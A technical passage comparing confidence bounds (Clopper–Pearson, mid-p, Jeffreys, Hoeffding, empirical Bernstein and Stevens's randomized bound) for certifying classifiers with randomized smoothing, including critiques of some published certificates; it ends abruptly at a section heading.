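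Some fields have good reasons to prefer Wilson intervals. Particle physicists estimate a detector's efficiency separately in many ranges of energy or angle, then check whether about two-thirds of the 68% intervals cross a theoretical curve. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (Dembinski and Schmelling, 2021) explains that Clopper–Pearson intervals would cross the curve too often, making the check unreliable. The physicists want intervals that contain the true efficiency 68% of the time on average, but a certificate guarantees a maximum failure rate for each input, so excess coverage on one image can't make up for a shortfall on another.

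### Mid-p and Jeffreys bounds

Other methods correct for skewness but still let coverage fall below 1 − α for some values of p. The mid-p bound changes the Clopper–Pearson test by counting only half the probability of the observed count. It solves

P(Bin(n, p) > k) + ½P(Bin(n, p) = k) = α

Garthwaite and colleagues proved that, among sensible methods without added randomness, none has one-sided coverage closer to 1 − α at any p. They also proposed requiring coverage to average at least 1 − α between each pair of neighbouring jumps in the saw-tooth. Clopper–Pearson meets this criterion, and mid-p meets it for n up to 200 and the usual values of α, but Wilson does not.

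Mid-p coverage is close to 1 − α but can fall below it, and the shortfall is largest where certification is most sensitive. At a unanimous count the equation becomes ½pⁿ = α, so the bound is (2α)^(1/n). For p just below this value, the failure rate is 2α, or 0.002 in the running example. The radius is 3.84, the same as if α had been doubled by mistake. The failure rate of mid-p never exceeds 2α, so running it at α/2 would be valid, but the resulting bound could never be higher than the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound at α.

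The Jeffreys bound is Bayesian. It updates a Beta(½, ½) prior for p with the count and takes the α-quantile of the resulting distribution, Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½). Away from the boundaries it is close to mid-p. Brown and colleagues note that the Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval, so its lower bound is always higher, which rules it out as a valid bound. At a unanimous count in the running example, the Jeffreys bound is 0.999946, which gives a radius of 3.87, and for p just below that bound it fails about 0.45% of the time. Brown and colleagues noticed this dip in coverage and suggested using the exact limit at a unanimous count, which removes the worst error but leaves smaller ones at other counts.

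Hall and Cai both used Edgeworth expansions to correct the normal approximation for skewness, according to *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009). Like the Jeffreys bound, Cai's corrected bound is on average about half a count closer to p than the Clopper–Pearson bound. It gets closer by letting coverage fall below 1 − α for some values of p.

A user could lower α until an approximate method's worst coverage is acceptable. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* tried this with the two-sided 95% Jeffreys interval for n between 1,000 and 1,500. To reach an expected length of 0.04 at p = 1/2, the adjusted interval needed 186 more observations than Clopper–Pearson.

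Gillibert and colleagues recommend mid-p for general use, because p and n vary between experiments and the errors average out. They think Clopper–Pearson may be better for comparing an observed proportion with a theoretical one under controlled conditions. Certification is closer to this second case, since the user fixes n and asks whether p is above a threshold. Brown and colleagues called Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative", but made an exception for users who insist on coverage of at least 1 − α at every p, which certification requires.

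### Forecasting the radius from fewer samples

Approximations are more useful for deciding how many samples to draw. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100x Sample Efficiency*, used the Wald formula to predict how much radius is lost when n is reduced. They approximate the typical Clopper–Pearson bound as p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n). To turn this into a radius, they replace Φ⁻¹ with a formula that Haim Shore published in 1982, which holds for p of at least 1/2:

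Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ [p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135] / 0.1975

They then keep only the terms proportional to 1/√n. The result depends on p_A through a factor that they treat as constant above p_A = 0.8, which leaves a simple rule:

radius with n samples / radius with unlimited samples ≈ 1 − 1.64z/√n

The noise level σ cancels out. Seferis and colleagues set z to the 1 − α/2 normal quantile, which is 3.29 at α = 0.001. A one-sided bound needs only 3.09, so their predictions are slightly pessimistic. The rule predicts 46% of the full radius with 100 samples, 83% with 1,000 and 95% with 10,000.

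They tested the rule on the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained, with α = 0.001 and several noise levels. The ratios below follow from the average radii they report:

| Radius kept | Forecast | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 samples instead of 10,000 | 88% | 81–87% | 70–82% |
| 100 samples instead of 10,000 | 49% | 51–55% | 44–49% |

The forecast is roughly right for an average over many images, though on ImageNet the loss from 10,000 to 1,000 samples was up to two and a half times as large as predicted. It is less reliable for the easiest images. By the paper's formula, the supposedly constant factor lies between 1.3 and 1.7 for p_A from 0.8 to 0.99, but reaches 2.8 at 0.999 and 5.5 at 0.9999. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation assumes p_A is not too close to 1. At p_A = 0.9999, the full radius is 3.72σ, so the rule predicts 1.71σ from 100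 samples, which is above the 1.50σ ceiling for that sample size.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to models that answer questions about images. Noise is added to the image, and the text is left unchanged. Because the answers are sentences, a second language model labels each one "harmful" or "harmless", and these labels are the votes. The paper also relaxes an assumption of the first paper, requiring only that most inputs have p_A above 0.7.

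They ran the method on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, using prompts from an earlier study of attacks that make such models comply with harmful requests. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the average radius from 100 samples was about 60% of that from 1,000 and about half of that from 10,000. The rule predicts 55% and 49%. The time saved matters more here than for image classifiers. On four A100 GPUs, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 samples and about 38 seconds with 1,000.

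The second model sometimes mislabels answers. If it mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same known rate ε, below 1/2, then a lower bound L on the share of answers labelled "harmless" implies a lower bound of (L − ε)/(1 − 2ε) on the share that are harmless. When L is above 1/2, this bound is at least as high as L, so the paper concludes that users can ignore the labelling errors and use L. That conclusion depends on the errors being symmetric, because L can be too high if the model mistakes harmful answers for harmless ones more often than the reverse.

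### Planning a sample size and issuing a certificate

Both papers use the approximation only to forecast, and compute the certificates from Clopper–Pearson bounds, so a wrong forecast cannot make a certificate false. If the forecast is too optimistic, the user draws too few samples and gets a smaller radius than expected.

A safe way to use the rule is to draw a small pilot sample, forecast the gain from a larger one, fix n, and then compute the bound from fresh samples only. The pseudocode in both papers instead picks the top class from the same votes it uses for the bound, which can double the failure probability.

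Reporting a forecast as a certificate would invalidate the guarantee. Suppose that all 100 copies in a pilot sample receive the same class. With σ = 1, this sample supports a certified radius of 1.50, and the rule predicts a radius of about 3.2 from 100,000 samples. But a class with p_A = 0.95 also wins all 100 votes in 0.6% of runs, which is six times the agreed failure rate, and its true probability justifies a radius of only 1.64.

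## When are Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds needed, and what do they cost?

When the base classifier's outputs are counted as votes, no valid deterministic bound is tighter than Clopper–Pearson. Some smoothed classifiers instead average the model's scores, and a total such as 98,765.4 does not come from a binomial distribution. Hoeffding's bound and the empirical Bernstein bound work for any independent numbers between 0 and 1, whether votes or scores. They assume less about the data and usually subtract more from the observed average, which reduces the radius most when the average is near 1, where the radius is most sensitive.

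### From Chernoff's bound to Hoeffding's

Both Chernoff's and Hoeffding's bounds start from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative random quantity can be far above its mean. Let S be the number of votes for the guessed class, and apply the inequality to e^(λS) for some positive λ:

P(S ≥ k) ≤ (1 − p + pe^λ)ⁿ e^(−λk)

This holds for every positive λ, so we can pick the one that makes the right side smallest. For any p below the observed share p̂ = k/n, the result is the Chernoff bound in relative-entropy form:

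P(S ≥ k) ≤ e^(−n·kl(p̂, p)), where kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The relative entropy kl(a, b) measures how different two coins are if they land heads with probabilities a and b. It is zero when a = b and grows as a and b move apart.

Clopper–Pearson rules out a candidate p when the probability of at least np̂ successes under p is at most α. The Chernoff test replaces that probability with an upper bound, exp(−n kl(p̂, p)), so its lower confidence bound L is the value below p̂ at which kl(p̂, L) = ln(1/α)/n. Clopper–Pearson therefore rules out every candidate that the Chernoff test rules out, and the Chernoff lower bound is never higher than the Clopper–Pearson lower bound.

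The Chernoff and Clopper–Pearson bounds are equal when the count is unanimous. With p̂ = 1, the relative entropy is ln(1/p), and the right side of the Chernoff inequality becomes pⁿ, the exact probability of n votes out of n. Both methods therefore give a lower bound of α^(1/n) and a radius of 3.81 in the running example. At k = 99,000, the Chernoff bound is slightly lower than the Clopper–Pearson bound (0.9888 against 0.9890), and the radius is 2.283 instead of 2.290.

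The Chernoff bound has no closed form for most counts. Hoeffding's bound gets one by replacing the relative entropy with something simpler. The curvature of kl(a, b) as a function of a is 1/(a(1 − a)), which is never below 4, so kl(a, b) is at least 2(a − b)². This is Pinsker's inequality for two coins. Setting 2(p̂ − L)² equal to ln(1/α)/n gives

L = p̂ − √(ln(1/α)/(2n))

*Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) points out that Hoeffding's 1963 paper contains a stronger and more general result than the one usually named after him.

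When a and b are close, kl(a, b) is approximately (a − b)²/(2b(1 − b)), where b(1 − b) is the variance of a single vote. Pinsker's inequality replaces this variance with 1/4, its largest possible value. That is nearly right at p = 0.6, where the variance is 0.24. At p = 0.99 the variance is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller than 1/4, so Hoeffding's margin is roughly five times as wide as it needs to be.

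In the running example, Hoeffding's margin is 0.0059 at every count. A unanimous count therefore gives L = 0.9941 and a radius of 2.52, which Clopper–Pearson can certify from about 1,170 unanimous votes. With n = 100,000 unanimous votes, Clopper–Pearson certifies a radius of 3.81. Hoeffding would need n²/(2 ln(1/α)) unanimous votes, or about 720 million, to certify the same radius.

A constant margin is useful for planning, because the user can calculate the sample size needed for a desired margin m, ln(1/α)/(2m²), before sampling and without guessing p.

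### The empirical Bernstein bound

Bennett's inequality, an older result, does take the variance into account. It gives a margin of √(2V ln(1/α)/n) + ln(1/α)/(3n), where V is the true variance of a single vote or score. The trouble is that nobody knows V. Maurer and Pontil replaced it with the sample variance Vₙ, computed from the same data:

L = average − √(2Vₙ ln(2/α)/n) − 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1))

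The first subtracted term is the ordinary sampling error, which shrinks when the observed values vary little. The second depends only on n and α. Maurer and Pontil proved that, with failure probability δ, the true standard deviation exceeds the sample one by at most √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)). They split α in half, using one half for this statement and the other for Bennett's inequality, which is why the formula has ln(2/α). Putting the larger standard deviation into Bennett's first term adds up to 2 ln(2/α)/(n − 1), and Bennett's second term adds ln(2/α)/(3n). The coefficients 2 and 1/3 sum to 7/3, so six-sevenths of the second subtracted term comes from having to estimate the variance.

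At a unanimous count the sample variance is zero, so only the second term of the empirical Bernstein bound remains. That term keeps the radius finite, whereas the Wald bound gives an infinite radius because it treats the true variance as zero too. At α = 0.001, the empirical Bernstein bound subtracts about 17.7/n from the observed proportion, while Clopper–Pearson subtracts 6.9/n. The resulting radius is 3.57 instead of 3.81, and matching the Clopper–Pearson radius takes about 2.6 times as many samples.

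The table shows how far each bound lies below the observed share in the running example, in votes out of 100,000.

| Copies that received another class | Clopper–Pearson | Chernoff | Empirical Bernstein (first + second term) | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 + 18 | 588 |
| 10 | 14 | 17 | 12 + 18 | 588 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 122 | 123 + 18 | 588 |
| 40,000 | 480 | 577 | 604 + 18 | 588 |

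The second term is larger with up to 20 dissenting copies. In the last row, the empirical Bernstein bound is worse than Hoeffding's because the variance is close to 1/4, so estimating it gains nothing. For votes, it is worse whenever the winning share is below about 0.69.

The empirical Bernstein bound is loose for small samples. With n = 100, its second term is 0.179, almost as much as Hoeffding's whole margin of 0.186. A hundred unanimous votes give a radius of 0.92, compared with 1.50 from Clopper–Pearson. To certify any radius at α = 0.001, Clopper–Pearson needs at least 10 unanimous votes, Hoeffding 14 and empirical Bernstein 37.

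These bounds make sense even for votes when the votes are independent but may have different distributions. Maurer and Pontil proved their bound for independent values of this kind, and the Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds also hold for them. Strictly speaking, Clopper–Pearson does not, but CERTIFY does not need the extra generality.

### Averaging scores instead of counting votes

Most classifiers give each class a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, and report the class with the highest score. Hard smoothing uses only the reported class for each noisy copy, while soft smoothing averages the scores over the copies and returns the class with the highest average. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) showed in *MACER* that the radius formula also holds for soft smoothing. If the top class's average score under noise is at least L, with L above 1/2, the soft smoothed classifier gives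 the same answer everywhere within σΦ⁻¹(L) of the input.

Hard and soft smoothing define different classifiers, and a certificate for one does not apply to the other. Suppose every noisy copy gives class A a score of 0.6. All the votes go to A, so hard smoothing certifies a radius of 3.81, but soft smoothing cannot certify more than 0.25 because the average score is only 0.6. Now suppose there are two classes, and class A scores 1.0 on half the copies and 0.4 on the rest. The votes split evenly, so CERTIFY almost always abstains, but the average score is 0.7 and the empirical Bernstein bound certifies a radius of 0.51.

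Zhai and colleagues used soft smoothing in MACER because the method trains a network by directly increasing its certified radius, which requires the gradient of that radius with respect to the network's weights. An average score changes smoothly as the weights change, whereas a vote count stays constant until a vote flips.

They also gave two procedures for certifying the soft smoothed classifier. Both follow CERTIFY's steps but use average scores instead of vote counts. To get L, one subtracts the Hoeffding margin from the guessed class's average score, and the other subtracts the empirical Bernstein margin. The Bernstein version needs only one more quantity, the sum of the squared scores, to compute the sample variance.

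Zhai and colleagues wrote these procedures but did not use them for their main results. They certified nine CIFAR-10 networks, from three training methods at three noise levels, using both hard votes with Clopper–Pearson bounds and soft scores with empirical Bernstein bounds. Hard votes consistently gave larger radii.

Part of that difference comes from the scores and part from the bound, and the experiment separates the two. As a setting called the inverse temperature, β, increases, each copy's top score approaches 1 and the rest approach 0, so averaging scores becomes equivalent to counting votes. A gap remained even when the data were practically identical, so it had to come from the empirical Bernstein bound being looser than Clopper–Pearson. At a unanimous count in the running example, the gap would be between 3.57 and 3.81.

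### Sharper bounds for an average score

For scores near 1, the Chernoff bound in relative-entropy form is better than either of MACER's bounds. It holds for scores as well as votes because, on the interval from 0 to 1, the curve e^(λz) lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. A score with mean μ therefore satisfies the same inequality as a vote with success probability μ, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. Solving kl(average, L) = ln(1/α)/n numerically gives a lower bound L that is never lower than Hoeffding's.

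Another option is to turn the scores back into votes at random. A fresh random draw for each copy gives a 1 with probability equal to that copy's score and a 0 otherwise. The resulting votes are independent, and each is a 1 with probability equal to the mean score, so Clopper–Pearson applies without approximation.

Chernoff and random votes both ignore that scores can vary much less than votes with the same mean. Empirical Bernstein can give a higher bound when they do. In the running example, an average score of 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives an empirical Bernstein bound of 0.9896, compared with 0.9888 from Chernoff and typically 0.9890 from random votes. At an average of 0.9999, empirical Bernstein gives the lowest bound of the three. Even if the scores did not vary at all, its second term would reduce the bound to 0.99972, compared with 0.99973 from Chernoff and typically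 0.99976 from random votes.

The user has to pick a method before seeing the second sample, because computing two bounds at α each and reporting the higher one can double the failure probability.

### Choosing how decisive the scores should be

MACER's comparison suggested that soft certification was not worthwhile. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) got the opposite result in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* by choosing the scores more carefully.

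They argue that turning scores into votes gives the top class the largest possible lead but can also raise the variance. A score that stays within a narrow band around 1/2 has a tiny variance, but thresholding it at 1/2 turns it into a coin flip, which has the largest possible variance. Softer scores vary less, but they also shrink the lead.

Their procedure, LVM-RS, searches for a compromise separately for each input. Using a small first sample, it tries three ways of turning the network's raw outputs into scores: hard votes, the usual softmax, and sparsemax, which sets small scores to exactly zero. It tests these at 50 temperatures from 0.01 to 50, where lower temperatures concentrate the score on the top class. It selects the combination with the largest empirical Bernstein radius, then computes the certificate from a fresh sample of size n.

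The baseline was a strong system by Carlini and colleagues, which removes noise from each copy before classifying it and certifies hard votes with Clopper–Pearson. On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, LVM-RS raised certified accuracy by 1.8 to 2.8 percentage points at the five radii tested. At a radius of 0.75, it rose from 41.0% to 43.8%. On ImageNet, with 10,000 samples, the largest gain was 2.3 points, at a radius of 1.0, and there was no gain at 1.5. The extra time was negligible on CIFAR-10, while on ImageNet the average time per image rose from 6.5 to 7.0 seconds.

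Empirical Bernstein is the looser bound for votes, so these gains must come from bounding a different quantity. For some inputs, that quantity is far enough above the vote share to make up for the looser bound. The improvement was clearest at high noise levels, where votes are more divided and unanimous counts are rarer.

If the temperature is tuned for each input, the certificate for x covers only the smoothed classifier with the temperature chosen for x. An attacker's altered input could lead the search to a different temperature, and so to a different smoothed classifier that the certificate for x does not cover. Using one temperature for all inputs, chosen on separate data, would avoid this but would presumably give up some of the gain.

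Training also affects the variance. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, the variance of a score under noise is at most σ²K², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and K is the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the score can change as the input moves. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) estimated this constant near the inputs for a 110-layer network. It fell from 235 when the network was trained without noise to 3.8 when it was trained with σ = 1. Delattre and colleagues expect smoother networks to have less varied scores and so tighter intervals. The certificate still has to use the variance measured in the sample, because the inequality is too loose. With K = 3.8 and σ = 1 it allows a variance of 14, while a score between 0 and 1 never has a variance above 1/4.

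### Bounding the lead directly

Computing fewer intervals can also tighten the bounds for soft scores. The standard approach to comparing the top class with its rivals bounds every class's average separately and divides α among the intervals. Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, instead computes the top class's lead over its strongest rival on each noisy copy and puts a single interval around the average lead. This is safe because the strongest rival can change from copy to copy, which can only make the average lead smaller than the lead between the averages.

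Liang tested this on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and very small samples, using a betting-based interval that adapts to the variance as empirical Bernstein does. The percentages below are the shares of test images certified at a threshold of 0.5. (Liang's tables call the thresholds radii, although the text says the curves use leads, which are proportional to them.)

| Noise samples | Separate intervals | One interval for the lead |
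|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.7% | 17.3% |
| 300 | 29.6% | 30.1% |
| 500 | 32.2% | 32.9% |

The relative gain is about 11% with 100 samples and 2% with 300 or 500. Drawing 500 samples instead of 100 doubles the certified share, so the method is mainly useful when drawing more samples is impractical.

The certificates in a second set of results are not sound, although they show much larger gains, up to 34% at 100 samples. The valid radius applies Φ⁻¹ to the average score. Liang's second method instead applies an approximation of Φ⁻¹ to each score and averages the results, which can give a much larger number. If half the scores are 0.6 and half are 0.999, Φ⁻¹ of the average is 0.84, while the average of the two Φ⁻¹ values is 1.67. The approximation underestimates Φ⁻¹ for scores above 1/2, but this does not make the resulting radius valid.

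The empirical Bernstein formula in Liang's paper has ln(1/α) where Maurer and Pontil have ln(2/α), so anyone who copies it is running their bound with α doubled. The figures in the table are unaffected because they use the other interval.

### Does thresholding the scores save samples?

If the application allows it, the user can fix a threshold τ in advance and count how many noisy copies score at least τ, instead of averaging the scores. The count is binomial, so Clopper–Pearson applies.

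*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) applies thresholding to a related task, conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The robust version maintains this guarantee when an attacker alters the input. Smaller sets are more useful. The strongest earlier method, CAS, uses average scores under noise, and its sets grew considerably with fewer than 2,000 samples per image. BinCP, the thresholded method, returned small sets on CIFAR-10 with about 150 samples per image.

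The difference was larger on ImageNet. With 2,000 samples and a 90% target, CAS returned all 1,000 labels, a set that always contains the correct label but is uninformative. The intervals must hold for all calibration images and classes at once, so each gets only a small fraction of the failure probability, and a loose bound then makes the label sets much larger.

BinCP differs from CAS in more than its interval, so the drop from 2,000 samples to 150 can't be attributed to Clopper–Pearson alone. A better test is to remove the correction for sampling error, which makes both methods invalid but shows how they would perform with unlimited samples. On ImageNet, the two methods produced sets of similar size without the correction. With it, BinCP's sets were fairly close to that size, while CAS's were much larger. Most of the difference between the methods on ImageNet therefore comes from the sampling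 correction.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also compared the intervals on simulated scores drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, Clopper–Pearson had a smaller error with 100 samples than empirical Bernstein had with 250. But the Clopper–Pearson error is in the share of scores above 0.6, while the empirical Bernstein error is in the average score. Even if we know exactly that a share s of scores is at or above τ, we can conclude only that the average is at least τs. With 1,000 samples, the paper reports a significant advantage for Clopper–Pearson only at low and high thresholds.

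For an ordinary classifier, further thresholding gains nothing because the votes in CERTIFY are already thresholded scores. Thresholding helps when the output is a number, such as a rating of how harmful a text is, and the user only needs to know that it stays on one side of a limit. If the average itself matters, the user has to use a bound for averages or turn the scores into random votes.

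## Can a randomized bound certify more than Clopper–Pearson?

A randomized bound can certify slightly more than Clopper–Pearson, which leaves part of the allowed failure probability unused at almost every p. In 1950, W. L. Stevens showed how to use all of it by adding one random number to the count. Voráček applied the idea to randomized smoothing in 2024. The resulting bound is never lower than Clopper–Pearson's, but the certificate then depends partly on a random draw unrelated to the classifier.

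### A random fraction of a vote

*On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability* (Kabaila, 2013) describes Stevens's method as adding a number V, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to the count and treating the total as the observation. The draw only separates runs with the same count, so a total of 99,000.3 still ranks above every total from 98,999 votes and below every total from 99,001.

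Voráček writes the same bound in terms of W, which corresponds to 1 − V. Where the Clopper–Pearson test counts the full probability of k, the randomized test includes only a fraction W of it:

L(k, W) = the smallest p at which P(Bin(n, p) > k) + W·P(Bin(n, p) = k) rises above α

Setting W = 1 gives the Clopper–Pearson bound for k, W = 0 gives the one for k + 1, and values in between give bounds in between. Thulin (2014), in *On split sample and randomized confidence intervals for binomial proportions*, places the mid-p bound in the same family, with W fixed at 1/2.

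The left-hand side rises with p, so a binary search between the two neighbouring Clopper–Pearson bounds finds L quickly. (Voráček calls the interval from L to 1 the "upper" interval, so that is the definition to copy from his paper.) In the running example, the radius moves within these limits:

| Copies that received another class | W = 1 (Clopper–Pearson) | W = 0.5 | W close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
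| 0 | 3.81 | 3.84 | no upper limit |
| 1 | 3.74 | 3.76 | 3.81 |
| 2 | 3.69 | 3.70 | 3.74 |
| 10 | 3.49 | 3.50 | 3.51 |

With 1,000 dissenting copies, the whole range is about 0.0004.

### How the draw uses up α

Suppose p = 0.9999. The Clopper–Pearson bound is too high when one copy or none dissents, which happens in 0.05% of runs. Exactly two copies dissent in another 0.23%. If the bound were too high in all of those runs too, the failure rate would be 0.28%, above the permitted 0.1%, so Clopper–Pearson must leave half of α unused. With two dissenting copies, the randomized bound is too high only when W is below about 0.22. That adds 22% of 0.23%, or 0.05%, and brings the total to exactly 0.1%.

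Voráček's proof does the same for any p. There is always one count, a, at which the failure probability runs out. Counts above a always produce a bound that is too high, counts below a never do, and a itself does so when W is less than (α − P(X > a)) / P(X = a), where X is the count. Multiplying this fraction by P(X = a) gives exactly the part of α that the higher counts left over. The saw-tooth disappears, and in the earlier example with two noisy copies the coverage becomes a flat 0.95. (The one exception is p = 1, which no bound can exceed.)

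### What "optimal" means here

Voráček also proved that, among all rules with coverage of at least 1 − α, the randomized bound has the highest chance of ruling out any given value below the true probability.

This result carries over to radii because certifying a radius r means ruling out probabilities below q = Φ(r/σ). For every radius that the true p_A would justify, no valid rule based on n votes is more likely to certify it than the randomized bound. The Clopper–Pearson result was weaker because it covered only deterministic rules whose bounds never fall as the count rises.

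The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma again. Any valid lower bound L gives a test that rejects q when L is above q, and this test wrongly rejects q with probability at most α. By the lemma, the best such test against a particular p rejects the counts with the highest ratio of probability under p to probability under q. This ratio increases with the count whenever p is above q, so for every such p the best test rejects the highest counts first and continues until the probability of wrongly rejecting q reaches α. Always rejecting the last count would usually push that probability above α, so the test rejects it only some of the time, using W to randomize.

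Felix, Garcia and Sousa (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach for Randomized Confidence Intervals*, compare choosing a set of counts to packing a knapsack. Each count is an item whose weight is its probability under q and whose value is its probability under p. The knapsack holds a total weight of α. If items can be cut, the best strategy is to take them from highest to lowest value per unit of weight and cut the last one to fit. A deterministic bound can't cut items, so it has to leave that one out.

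The theorem applies to a fixed number of votes and does not quantify the advantage. A user with enough compute to draw more samples may gain more from them than from randomizing the bound.

### The gain on CIFAR-10

Voráček compared the two bounds on a CIFAR-10 classifier from earlier work, a 110-layer ResNet smoothed with σ = 0.12. He certified 500 test images, every twentieth in the set, with α = 0.001, and reports the result only as a pair of certified-accuracy curves. The curves differ most noticeably at the right-hand end, where p_A is close to 1 and the randomized curve continues a little further than the Clopper–Pearson one.

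The formula for the unanimous count (below) shows how much further the randomized bound can certify. With the standard 100,000 samples and σ = 0.12, the largest radius Clopper–Pearson can certify is 0.457. Of the images with a unanimous count, about half would still be certified at a radius of 0.461, a tenth at 0.469 and a hundredth at 0.489. So half of these images gain 0.003 or less, which is smaller than changing a single pixel by one brightness step.

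Voráček claims "strictly stronger certificates" in his abstract. This is accurate because every draw with W below 1 raises the bound for any count above zero. The randomized bound also completely resolves the conservatism of Clopper–Pearson in coverage, as he says, but it hardly changes the radius for most images.

### The unanimous count and the infinite radius

If all n copies receive the guessed class, no higher count is possible and the test compares W·pⁿ with α. The bound is

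L(n, W) = (α/W)^(1/n), or 1 if W ≤ α

A smaller W has the same effect as a larger α, or as more unanimous votes. In the running example:

| W | Radius | Unanimous votes Clopper–Pearson needs for the same radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.81 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.84 | 111,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.91 | 150,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.07 | 300,000 |
| 0.002 | 4.35 | 997,000 |
| 0.001 or less | infinite | no number is enough |

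Excluding the infinite cases, the average gain is about 0.04. A user could get the same gain from Clopper–Pearson by drawing about a fifth more samples. The relative gain is larger for small samples. With 100 unanimous votes, W = 0.5 raises the radius from 1.50 to 1.55.

The last row of the table is an odd consequence of exact coverage. When W is at most α, W·pⁿ is at most α for every p, so the test rules out every probability below 1, making the lower bound 1 and the radius infinite. Any rule whose bound exceeds p with probability exactly α at every p below 1 must behave this way. If p is extremely close to 1, practically every run is unanimous, so the bound for a unanimous count must exceed p with probability α. This holds however close p is to 1, and only a bound of 1 exceeds all such values.

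The same rule can issue a certificate without any samples. When n = 0, it returns a bound of 0 if W is above α and 1 otherwise. With α = 0.001, one user in a thousand would receive an infinite radius for a model that never ran. The failure probability is still 0.001, but the certificate contains no information about the model.

A single infinite radius also makes the average certified radius infinite. Any image with p_A above zero has some chance of a unanimous count and W ≤ α, so its expected radius is infinite. If 4,000 images in a test set of 10,000 have unanimous counts, about four of them will receive an infinite radius, and the average will be infinite in 98% of evaluations. With 200 unanimous images out of 500, it will be infinite in 18%. Certified accuracy does not have this problem, because each image counts at most once at any radius.

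A user who wants to report an average radius has to cap the radii, and the average depends on the cap. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so no two are more than about 55 apart. Capping at 55 makes the expected radius finite, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of a radius of 55 still adds 0.055 to it, more than the ordinary gain of 0.04.

A better solution is to replace every W below 0.1 with 0.1. This can only lower the bound, so the bound remains valid, and the largest radius becomes 3.91. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) recommends a similar limit for other randomized intervals, because readers may distrust an interval that is very short by luck. For one of its intervals, randomization reduces the average length to 67% of the original, or to 71% with the limit.

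### Same votes, different certificates

Statisticians have known about Stevens's interval for over seventy years but rarely use it. Felix, Garcia and Sousa (2026), in *FRCI*, attribute this to an interpretation that many find unintuitive and to awkward implementation, which their R package addresses. Recent certification work such as *Double Down on Defense* still uses the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound.

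Kabaila sets out the usual objections. Two scientists who apply the method to the same count will get different intervals, and the difference comes from a number unrelated to their question. He adds a third objection, based on some statisticians' view that an inference should treat as fixed anything whose distribution does not depend on the unknown quantity. The random draw meets this condition, and once it is fixed, only the count is left to learn from, which leads back to an interval without randomization.

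One way to remove the ambiguity is not to draw W. Geyer and Meeden (2005), in *Fuzzy and Randomized Confidence Intervals and P-Values*, proposed reporting a "fuzzy" interval, which gives each candidate p a degree of membership between 0 and 1, equal to the probability over W that the test would not reject it. After 100,000 unanimous votes, the membership is 0 for every p below 0.999931, 0.5 at about 0.999938, and close to 0.999 near p = 1. Everyone with the same count reports the same function. But a membership of 0.5 doesn't give a yes or no answer to someone who has to decide whether an image is safe at radius 3.84.

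Averaging over many draws of W doesn't work either. The test compares a p-value with α, and for a unanimous count that p-value is W·pⁿ, which averages ½pⁿ over draws of W. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements* cites a 1982 result by Rüschendorf that an average of dependent p-values must be doubled to be valid, unless more is known about their dependence. Doubling ½pⁿ gives pⁿ, the Clopper–Pearson p-value.

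The more serious danger is that a user may redraw W until the radius looks good. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements* warns that someone could do this and then publish the random seed "for reproducibility". Redrawing does limited damage for most counts, because even W = 0 only adds one vote, but it can make the radius infinite when the count is unanimous. Choosing the best of ten draws raises the failure probability to about 1% when p is very close to 1. With a unanimous count, about 700 draws, which take a fraction of a second, give a 50% chance of an infinite radius.

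### Are the noise samples not random already?

Defenders of randomized intervals can reply that many statistical methods already use random numbers. This reply seems especially apt for smoothing, because two people who run CERTIFY on the same image will usually get different counts, and a dishonest user can already rerun the whole procedure and keep the best result.

The reply is convincing at moderate p_A. At p_A = 0.9999, the number of dissenting copies typically varies by about three from run to run, while W changes the result by at most one vote, so anyone who accepts the sampling variation has little reason to reject the variation from W.

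Thulin distinguishes randomized binomial intervals from other random methods in statistics, such as the bootstrap, where more computing can make the effect of the random numbers as small as the user likes. For a randomized binomial interval, the effect never disappears at a given n, though it shrinks as n grows. In Thulin's two-sided 95% example with 2 successes in 10 trials, the random draw moves the upper limit over a range equal to 23% of the interval's average length. With 40 successes in 200 trials, this falls to 4.5%. Thulin's point has less force here because a user of CERTIFY can draw more noise samples more easily than a medical trial can recruit more patients.

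The reply fails for the easiest images, which gain most from W. If p_A is 0.9999999, 99% of CERTIFY runs are unanimous and give the same Clopper–Pearson radius, 3.81σ, so W is practically the only source of variation. Rerunning CERTIFY with the ordinary bound can never produce a radius above 3.81σ, and each attempt takes another 100,000 network runs. A user who redraws W instead doesn't need to run the network again, and the radius has no upper limit.

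### Fixing W in advance

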